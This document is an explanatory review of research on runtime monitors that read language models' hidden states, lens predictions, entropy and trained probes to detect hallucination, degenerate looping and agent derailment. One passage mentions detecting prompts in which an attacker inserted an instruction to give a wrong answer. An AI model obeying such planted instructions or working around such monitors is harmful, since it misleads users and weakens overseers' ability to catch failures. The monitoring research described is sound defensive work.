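# Hidden-State Trajectories as Runtime Signals of Language Model Failure

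## Hidden states, trajectories and the failures to be predicted

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. To make each prediction, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token at every layer. These vectors are called hidden states, and a hidden-state trajectory is the path they trace as the model processes a text. Researchers are increasingly studying whether they can use these trajectories to detect when a model is stating something false, is about to repeat itself endlessly, or has gone off course in a multi-step task. The model computes hidden states anyway as it runs, so a monitor can read them before the text is finished, often without needing a second model.

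### How a transformer builds its hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) uses three small models with 12 to 28 layers and vectors of 768 to 2,048 numbers. Larger models have more layers and longer vectors.

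Each layer then changes every token's vector in two moves. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

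Each part adds an update to the vector rather than replacing it, so the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is the embedding plus all updates so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that in most current models each part applies to its own input. This omission matters when measuring distances, because a vector can grow much longer from one layer to the next while the following layer, which works on the rescaled copy, receives nearly the same input.

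After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and turns the result into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again for the new token.

### Two paths through one grid

*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) describes the hidden states of a run as a two-dimensional array with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. A column is one token's layer trajectory, its hidden states from the first layer to the last. A row is the token trajectory at one layer, the hidden states of successive tokens.

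A layer trajectory has a fixed number of steps, and each step adds an update to a running sum, so neighbouring points usually share most of their content. Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, base their theory of generation on the assumption that each update is small relative to the vector it is added to. In a token trajectory, by contrast, each token starts from its own embedding and receives information about earlier tokens only through attention, so a large jump may simply reflect a comma after a noun. A token trajectory also gets longer as the text does, so any total taken along it depends partly on the length of the text.

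Studies also differ in what each point on a trajectory represents. Pandey and colleagues usually average over all tokens of a prompt at each layer. Vilas and colleagues average over blocks of 500 tokens, *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) averages over each step of a written solution, and *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) follows the model across the turns of a conversation. Averaging removes noise but can also hide the failure. For example, if a model repeats one 30-token sentence for pages, successive 500-token averages are nearly identical, and the trajectory appears to have stopped.

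### Measuring a path

Let $x_0, \dots, x_n$ be the points of either path and $v_i = x_i - x_{i-1}$ the steps between them. The step size $\|v_i\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between neighbours. All step sizes together make up the path length, and the straight-line distance from the first point to the last is the net displacement. Dividing one by the other gives

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i\|}{\|x_n - x_0\|},$$

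which *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) and *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) both compute across layers under the name length-to-chord ratio. It equals 1 for a straight path and grows with every detour. The turning angle compares two successive steps:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{v_i\cdot v_{i+1}}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_{i+1}\|}.$$

An angle of 0° means the path continues straight, and 180° means it fully reverses. Pandey and colleagues measure this angle across layers. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) measure it across tokens and average three successive angles to describe how sharply the recent path bends. Cosine similarity is the same fraction, without the arccos, applied to two hidden states instead of two steps. It is 1 when both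 vectors point in the same direction from the origin, regardless of their lengths.

Four paths in a plane show how the numbers behave. A real hidden state has hundreds or thousands of coordinates rather than two, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Path | Step sizes | Path length | Net displacement | Ratio | Turning angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (3,4), (6,8) | 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0° |
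| (0,0), (3,4), (0,0), (3,4) | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 180°, 180° |
| (0,0), (3,4), (3.6,4.8), (3.66,4.88) | 5, 1, 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1 | 0°, 0° |
| (0,0), (3,0), (3,3), (0,3), (0,0) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 0 | undefined | 90°, 90°, 90° |

The ratio clearly separates the first path, which goes straight, from the second, which moves back and forth between two points. It does not separate the first path from the third, which has nearly stopped but has the same ratio; only the step sizes show the difference. The ratio is undefined for the fourth path, which returns to its start, because computing it would require dividing by zero. If a path almost returns to its start, the ratio is very large and unstable.

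Angles also need a baseline. Two randomly chosen directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles, so *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* counts departures from about 90° as bending. That baseline suits a path with independent steps. If the points are independent and scattered around a common centre, each step tends to undo part of the one before it, and the typical angle is about 120°. An average angle of 110° therefore indicates a slight tendency to double back relative to the 90° baseline, but a slight straightening relative to the 120° baseline.

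One more quantity comes from the model's output. Token entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits. A low value does not make the favoured token right. Entropy is cheap to compute, and a geometric score that merely tracked it would be redundant. King and colleagues found only a loose tie between the two: in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, two older open models, the bend of the token trajectory correlated with next-token entropy at about 0.15 at best, which corresponds to roughly 2% of the variance.

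### Settling, oscillation, collapse and looping

These four words recur in the literature, often accompanied by many ideas from physics. Each can be defined plainly using the quantities above.

A path settles when its step sizes, relative to the length of the vectors, shrink towards zero and stay there, as on the third path in the table. Settling depth is a related measure for predictions. It is the earliest layer at which the top next-token prediction is one that stays the same from that layer on. The logit lens reads these predictions by applying the model's output step to middle layers. A path oscillates when its turning angles stay near 180° and its ratio climbs while the points remain in a small region. It loops when each point $x_i$ lies close to the point $x_{i-k}$, for some fixed $k$, although the steps in between remain large. The fourth path loops with $k = 4$, and a path that moves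 back and forth between two points loops with $k = 2$.

In collapse, the hidden states of many tokens, or of many answers, move closer together until their average distance from the mean is small or until they differ only along a few directions. Collapse concerns the states as a group more than their order. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define a version of this for layers. Their reference point is the average hidden state over uninformative inputs such as "Hello". They call a layer contractive within some region if it multiplies every state's distance from that point by at most a fixed factor below 1. If successive layers each halve the distance, a distance of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1, and the differences between inputs shrink too.

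None of these patterns is an established cause of failure. Zhang and colleagues use equations to describe generation as movement down a landscape towards attractors, which are regions that draw in nearby paths. They say that they infer both the landscape and the attractors from how the paths behave, and that they cannot derive either from the model's weights.

Interventions provide somewhat stronger evidence. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) used prompts that one model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes with a hallucination, and copied hidden states between the two kinds of run at the first generation step. At the most effective layer, copying a state from a hallucinated run made 87.5% of correct runs go wrong, while copying a state from a correct run corrected 33.3% of hallucinated ones. The hidden state evidently carries the failure, as expected, since the model computes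 every output from it. But copying a state transfers all of its content, so the effect can't be attributed to the shape of the trajectory.

King and colleagues came closer to testing trajectory shape. They nudged single hidden states by a fifth of the local step size. Nudges aligned with the recent path shifted entropy together with the path's bend, but nudges in directions unrelated to the path did not. This links bending to uncertainty in two models, but does not show whether bending is related to any failure.

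### Three failures and their labels

A trained detector learns whatever its labels mark, which may differ from the failure its designers had in mind.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call an output a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false in a stated reference world. If a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address, the answer is a hallucination when the reference is the passage but not when it is the real world. *HalluLens* (2025) uses consistency with the input or the training data as its test and treats factual truth separately, so an answer that matches the training data but has since become outdated is not a hallucination.

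Few experiments check facts one by one; most ask questions with short reference answers and compare the model's answers with those. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports that several well-known detection papers accept an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, exceeds 0.3 or 0.5. Others ask a model whether the two mean the same. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers that the capital is Canberra, where parliament has sat since 1927, a strict comparison marks the answer as a hallucination because the reference does not support the clause about parliament, even though that clause is true.

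Valjakka and colleagues used 900 human labels to test how the instructions given to an LLM judge affect its hallucination labels. When they told GPT-5.4 to judge Mistral-7B's answers by whether the reference supported them, its agreement with the human labels was 0.02 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 144 of its errors were correct answers labeled as hallucinations. When they told it to judge factual correctness, agreement rose to 0.62. Two human annotators reached 0.81 on a subset of 300 answers from all three models in the study. A detector trained on labels based on reference support would largely learn to flag verbose answers.

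In solutions with many steps, *Where Does Reasoning Break?* labels the first wrong step and every later step as wrong, since the later steps build on an error. This is defensible, but it concentrates the error labels towards the end of solutions, so a detector could score well just by tracking each step's position in the solution.

Degenerate repetition looks easier to label. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures coverage, the share of a text that one recurring token sequence accounts for, and places the loop's onset at the point from which the dominant sequence recurs without a gap. Such rules find little besides verbatim repetition. In one run that Pipis and colleagues describe, a small model working on a competition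 problem kept re-deriving the same fact before it began repeating a single statement. The 30-token rule will catch the second stage but may miss the first.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached the limit of 4,096 tokens and quote the place where a loop began, if there was one. People then reviewed the test cases. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops but kept the starting point Claude had marked in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases. The start of a loop is therefore less certain than its presence, which matters because an alarm's lead time depends on when the loop starts.

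The third failure, derailment, occurs in agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. An agent derails at the point after which it makes no more progress on its task. Experiments seldom mark that point. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) looked for behavioural signals in three public collections of agent runs, with failure rates between 52% and 83%. The labels in these collections record only how each run ended. A failed run may have gone wrong at the third step or at the last, and some tasks were beyond the agent from the start. A detector trained on such labels learns only which runs end badly. The failures also overlap, since an agent can hallucinate about its surroundings. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that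 claims to see an object, where the truth of the claim may depend on whether the agent has picked up a lamp.

### AUROC by counting pairs

Most detector results are reported as an AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failure above a random success. If two failed runs have alarm scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a failure with a success. The failure at 0.9 outranks all three successes and the failure at 0.4 outranks two, so the score orders five of the six pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. A tied pair counts as half correct. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

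AUROC is convenient to report because it needs no alarm threshold, but it doesn't measure how early a warning comes. Every degenerate response in the data of De Negri and colleagues ran to the token limit, so a rule that fires only on the last permitted token reached an almost perfect AUROC while giving no advance warning. When runs from many tasks are pooled, a score can also reach a high AUROC just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. A within-task AUROC avoids this by comparing failed runs only with successful runs of the same task.

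The choice of labels can change a detector's measured performance even when the detector involves no training. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored a Mistral model's answers by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to its own words. On one set of questions, the AUROC was 0.852 with labels based on word overlap and 0.584 with labels from a model judge. In a separate check, the judge's labels agreed with people far better than the word-overlap labels did. Simple rules based on answer length also rivalled several elaborate detectors in the paper.

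### One state or a whole path

The simplest detector reads a single hidden state. De Negri and colleagues compute, at each token $t$,

$$s_t = \sigma\big(w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_t) + b\big),$$

where LN normalises the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier as a whole is a probe. Its score at token $t$ depends on the state at that token alone.

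Other detectors use a trajectory of hidden states. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) keeps a running sum of evidence from successive hidden states and raises an alarm when it detects a shift towards repetition. Vilas and colleagues measure, among other things, how closely each step of the token trajectory aligns with the net displacement, which can be computed in full only after the reasoning ends.

The paths in the plane show what such a detector might gain. The point (3,4) is halfway along the straight path and at the end of the shuttling path, so a detector has to read the path, not just the point, to score the two cases differently. But the example overstates this advantage, because attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into a real hidden state. A single vector may well contain a trace of the text's return to an earlier state, which a probe could detect. Path scores can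 also grow with the length of the text.

Neither kind of detector can assess a particular attempt at the very start. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt have identical hidden states until their first differing token, so any score computed before that token reflects only the question. After that token, reading the trajectory is justified only if its shape separates failures from successes better than a single hidden state, token entropy and text length already do on the same runs.

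## When a prediction settles across layers

A monitor can follow a layer trajectory by converting each layer's hidden state into a prediction. It can then record the layer at which the final answer became the top prediction and how often the top prediction changed before that. Answers that emerge late or after many changes may plausibly be wrong more often. Testing this requires a method for extracting predictions from intermediate layers, which the model never decodes directly, and the choice of method affects the result.

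### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens, which dates from a 2020 analysis of GPT-2, needs no training. It takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the normalisation that the model normally applies after its last layer. It then multiplies the result by the model's output matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

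$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Suppose the normalised state is (1, 2) and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the output matrix are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1.5) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Lyon". The scores are 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the top prediction at this layer is "Paris".

This works at all because the last hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus the updates of all later layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting those later updates to zero. That is a poor approximation if the updates have a consistent direction. For example, if later layers always subtract 5 from some coordinate, the logit lens, which reads the state before the subtraction, will favour the tokens tied to that coordinate,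 whatever the text.

Belrose and colleagues found large errors of this kind. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average token probabilities from the logit lens differed from those of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. These errors arise partly because a few coordinates with very high variance appear at some layers and not at others, and because the way coordinates vary together drifts with depth.

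Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction before the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, bringing the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, training does not reward the lens for extracting knowledge that the model itself does not use. To check that the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the hidden states of Pythia-410M at layer 18. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation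 of 0.89.

### Settling depth

The table below gives invented settling depths for an eight-layer model completing "The capital of … is" for four countries. Settling depth is the layer from which the top prediction stays the same. In this example, each city's name is a single token.

| Layer | France | Australia | Turkey | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the | the | the |
| 2 | the | the | the | a |
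| 3 | a | a | the | the |
| 4 | Paris | Sydney | Istanbul | Almaty |
| 5 | Paris | Sydney | Istanbul | Almaty |
| 6 | Paris | Canberra | Istanbul | Almaty |
| 7 | Paris | Sydney | Istanbul | Astana |
| 8 | Paris | Sydney | Istanbul | Astana |
| Settling depth | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Flips | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Answer | right | wrong | wrong | right |

A flip is a change in the top prediction from one layer to the next. The France and Australia examples fit the intuition that wrong answers settle late and flip more. Turkey and Kazakhstan do not fit it, because a model may settle on a common misconception as early as on a fact, and may reach a little-known fact only after its last layers replace a more famous city as the top prediction. Whether settling depth predicts error depends on how common each of these cases is.

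There is better evidence that settling depth reflects difficulty. Belrose and colleagues compared the settling depth of Pythia-12B's answer to each question with the point in training after which that answer stopped changing. On all eleven multiple-choice tasks in their table, questions that the model learned later also tended to settle at later layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. When they used the logit lens instead of the tuned lens, the correlation was negative on two of the tasks, at −0.10 and −0.34.

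*SanSi* (2026) shows the same tendency in a model that runs its layers in loops. On puzzles built from chains of statements about who is lying, the answer settled on average at loop 1.0 for chains of length 1, loop 2.3 for length 8 and loop 4.2 for length 16. Hard questions also produce more errors, so a link between late settling and error could arise from difficulty alone.

### Guess, then refine

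In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four open models continuing passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early predictions, and nearly all of the first-layer predictions that fell outside the thousand most common tokens. The paper describes this pattern as "guess-then-refine", in which early layers predict common words because they have little context available, and later layers replace them with words that fit.

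This result also depends on the lens, because rare tokens dominate the early layers when the logit lens is used instead. To check whether the tuned lens had just learned to favour common tokens, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the top prediction in early layers far more often than other tokens with similar training weight.

How soon a prediction emerges also depends heavily on the kind of word. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token fact, the tokens emerged around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. The second and third emerged at earlier layers because the first token largely determines them. An average over a whole answer therefore depends on its grammar and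 on how many names it contains, and can differ between two equally true answers for those reasons alone.

A smaller comparison in the same paper goes against the idea that errors emerge late. The first token of a multi-token answer needed more layers than a single-token answer when the models recalled a fact correctly, but not when they produced a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wrong fact may take less computation to produce.

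### Do wrong answers settle later?

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) ran the most direct test in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They gave five models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and asked for a single letter. They used the tuned lens to follow each letter's probability across layers, then averaged the curves for the chosen letter separately for right and wrong answers.

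The curves for correct and wrong answers almost matched, with the probability of the chosen letter rising abruptly at the same layers in both. After the rise, the curve for wrong answers stayed somewhat lower, but that is a difference in final confidence, which a monitor can get from the output without any lens. The distributions of settling depth also peaked at the same layers. If most of a model's predictions settle at a few fixed layers, settling depth can't vary much with correctness or anything else.

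Kim and colleagues also computed the correlation between giving a wrong answer and settling late, for each model on each dataset (some datasets appear in more than one version). They report that 97% of the correlations are above zero and 80% are below 0.3. However, of the 85 correlations in their table, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3. The values range from −0.17 to 0.48. By either count, wrong answers tend to settle later, but the tendency is weak.

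A difference between right and wrong answers can be reliable on average and still be of little use for judging single answers. Suppose right answers settle at layer 20 on average and wrong ones at layer 22, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 layers. With 2,500 answers in each group, the gap is about 18 times its standard error, but the correlation between error and depth is 0.24 and the AUROC is only 0.64.

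Flagging every answer that settles after layer 24 would catch 31% of wrong answers but also flag 16% of right ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 174 of every 1,000 answers would be flagged, and only 31 of those would be wrong. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, and the highest value in Kim and colleagues' table corresponds to about 0.78.

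Their setup also can't show that a particular attempt went wrong. The settling depth of a single-letter answer is fixed before the model has written anything, so it reflects only the question.

Kim and colleagues also report that the gap in settling depth between wrong and right answers grows with a model's competence at a task. They measure competence by accuracy adjusted for guessing. On questions with four options, for example, 70% accuracy scores 0.6, because it is 45 percentage points above chance out of a possible 75. Across datasets, this trend was statistically significant in two of the five models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and just missed significance in a third. The two largest models showed no significant trend.

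The paper treats the trend as preliminary evidence that more capable models adapt their processing more to uncertainty, but there is a simpler possible explanation. When a model scores near chance on a dataset, most of its right answers are lucky guesses, produced in the same way as its wrong ones, so the gap has to be small. It can grow only once right answers reflect knowledge, and that could happen even if the model handles uncertainty the same way throughout.

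### Flips when the evidence is poor

Counting how often a prediction flips between layers uses more of the trajectory than settling depth does, since a prediction can flip many times and still settle at an ordinary layer. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked three vision-language models whether an object was present in a photograph. They used the tuned lens to see whether "yes" or "no" scored higher at each layer, and counted how often the leading answer changed. It changed more often as they added more noise or blur to the image. In clean images, it changed more often for objects that GPT-5 rated as less prominent given the image's labels.

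Fedzechkina and colleagues compared good evidence with bad, whereas Kim and colleagues, who did not find a similar effect, compared right answers with wrong ones. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test whether answers with more flips were more often wrong. Heavy noise does cause errors, because it pushes the models towards answering "no", but a model can also settle quickly on a wrong "no".

Flips would also be an indirect way to detect a bad image. In the same study, a linear probe on the best single layer estimated the strength of noise across the whole photograph with a squared error of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 1 for a baseline without information.

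Flip counts ignore the size of a change, so a shift from 51% to 49% between two nearly tied options counts as much as one from 95% to 5%. Some flips may also come from the lens. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained their lenses on ordinary text, so the lenses may not give accurate predictions for questions about images.

### Late settling as useful effort

A different line of work treats late settling as a good sign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning, and measured how many of their tokens settle in the last layers. They used the plain logit lens and compared each layer's whole probability distribution with the final one. Their measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and, in bits, 1 for distributions that share no tokens:

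$$D_{t,\ell} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,\ell}}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_{t,L}) - \tfrac12 H(p_{t,\ell}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $p_{t,\ell}$ is the distribution for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer. A token settles at the first layer where the difference falls to 0.5 or less. A token that settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model) is a "deep-thinking token". The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

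This differs from the settling depth in the table of capitals. Under this rule, a token whose differences at successive layers are 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 settles at the second layer, even though its distribution moves away again at the third.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses to each question. Responses with higher ratios were more often correct. The ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best confidence measure and −0.594 for length. The ratio's correlation was negative in two of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including one of −0.657.

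These correlations are much larger than those of Kim and colleagues, but the two are not comparable. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five bins by their ratio and correlated the bins with their average accuracy. If the bins were evenly spaced and had accuracies of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, the correlation would be 1, even though the ratio would be almost useless for predicting whether a single response was correct.

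Their second experiment is more informative about individual attempts because it compares responses to the same question. They drew 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among them. Across two models and four benchmarks, this always matched or beat a vote among all 48, by up to 3.4 percentage points, while using about half the compute.

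The ratio therefore seems to carry some information about the attempt, though the gains are small. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 92.7% to 94.7%, a gain of less than one problem. Measuring the ratio over 100 tokens instead of 50 gave an accuracy of 92.0%.

It is less clear whether the ratio measures effort. Chen and colleagues show one response in which function words and stock phrases settled early, while results after an operator such as "+" or "=" and the final answer settled late. The answer "13" began to appear at earlier layers once it was already in the text. A response with steady calculation will then have a higher ratio than one with padding and repetition, regardless of how the model processes each token. This would fit the negative correlation between length and accuracy.

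Late settling can reflect effort and also warn of errors. Hard questions may settle late and produce more errors, while among several attempts at the same question, those with more calculation and less padding do better. The studies also measure different tokens, a single answer letter in one and every token of a long solution in the other. A monitor would therefore need a separate threshold for each use, since late settling could suggest an error in an answer letter but a better solution in a chain of reasoning.

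### What a lens cannot show

A lens expresses everything as a prediction of the next token, so it can miss information that no vocabulary token captures or that bears on a later part of the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured part of this loss on computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. A linear probe identified the colour of the object in question 85% of the time from the best single hidden state of Qwen3-VL-8B, but 62% of the time from the lens's scores for "yes" and "no" across all layers, where chance is 12%. Information about whether an answer is well founded could be lost in the same way.

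Lens readings are also correlational, and interventions on the model confirm only some of them. Gupta and colleagues used the lens to find that models answering multiple-choice questions first rank the valid options highest and later choose among them. They then copied a hidden state from a sentiment task into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated. It did not in Llama-3-8B, partly because "neutral", which was not a valid option, ranked among the lens's top predictions.

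*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a different intervention, which removed the direction of the answer token from the hidden states. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one reasoning benchmark. The content a lens picks up can therefore strongly affect the output. Showing that late settling itself causes errors would require delaying a prediction without changing its content.

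It is also unclear how much the full series of predictions adds to one well-chosen hidden state. Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens trajectories to detect prompts in which an attacker had inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer, and the AUROC was at or near 1 on five of nine tasks. A simpler score, based on how far the hidden state at one middle layer lies from those of normal prompts, did equally well on six tasks, better on two, and worse on one.

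## Entropy and trained probes as signals of hallucination

A trajectory score has to beat simpler scores. Some of these, such as token entropy or the disagreement among several sampled answers, need only the model's output. Others come from a probe applied to a single hidden state. Probes take little compute and often detect hallucinations better than output-based scores, but they can fail on kinds of text or falsehood missing from their training data.

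### Uncertainty about wording and about fact

Token entropy rises whenever several next tokens are plausible, even if they all lead to the same answer. If a model asked for the capital of France is equally likely to begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", the entropy of that first token is 1.58 bits, although every continuation may name Paris. Average entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong. Once a model has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the rest of the sentence may follow with little entropy, so an average over all tokens makes the answer look confident.

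In one example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction includes refineries, mills and power plants. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector but phrased it differently, so entropy computed from the probabilities of the word sequences wrongly flagged the answer.

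They also distinguish confabulations from misconceptions learned from training data. A confabulation is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change it. For example, a model may correctly name the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C in one run and incorrectly name it as KRAS G12D in the next. A learned misconception is also wrong, but the model repeats it every time.

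### Entropy over meanings

To detect confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to the same question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which a second language model or a smaller model trained for the purpose decides. In the simplest version, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and the semantic entropy is

$$H_{\mathrm{SE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

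The table shows three invented sets of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra ten times, in six wordings used 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times | 2.45 bits | 0 bits |
| Canberra six times (wordings used 3, 2 and 1 times), Sydney three times (2 and 1), Melbourne once | 2.45 bits | 1.30 bits |
| "Sydney" ten times | 0 bits | 0 bits |

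In the second set, the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332 bits. The wording varies just as much in the first set, but the meaning never changes. The method misses the error in the third set, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over word sequences and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a failure, including consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

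Grouping can also wrongly separate answers that do not conflict. For a question about when a television service launched, some answers gave the year and others the exact date, so the method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty. Long texts need extra steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

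For a short question, all sampled answers share one score. In the second row of the table, the six right answers and the four wrong ones all have a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. The score can be a sign that the model is guessing, but it doesn't separate the wrong guesses from the right ones.

### How to train a linear probe

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. A probe avoids most of that cost, but someone has to train it first. The usual procedure is to run the model on many questions, store a hidden state from each answer, and label each answer 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if it is not. With $\sigma$ written out, the probe's score for a hidden state $h$ is

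$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

which serves as the estimated probability of a hallucination.

Suppose $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (0.8, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.3$. Then $w \cdot h + b = 0.8$ and $p \approx 0.69$. The loss for this example is $-\ln p \approx 0.37$ if the answer is a hallucination and $-\ln(1-p) \approx 1.17$ if it is not. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the total loss over all examples, usually with an added penalty on large weights so that the probe relies less on chance patterns in the training set.

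The layer to probe should be chosen on data separate from the data used to report results. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) divided 600 trials into three equal parts. They fitted a probe at every layer on the first part, chose the best layer on the second, refitted the probe at that layer on both parts, and reported results only on the third. The chosen layer was between 49% and 92% of the way through the model, and in 10 of 16 models it changed when they repeated the procedure with a different random seed.

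Choosing the layer on the test data would inflate the probe's measured accuracy. With 200 trials, the measured accuracy of a probe that guesses at random between two labels has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If 30 layers gave independent results, the best would reach about 57% by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but a gain of two or three points over another method could easily come from choosing the layer this way.

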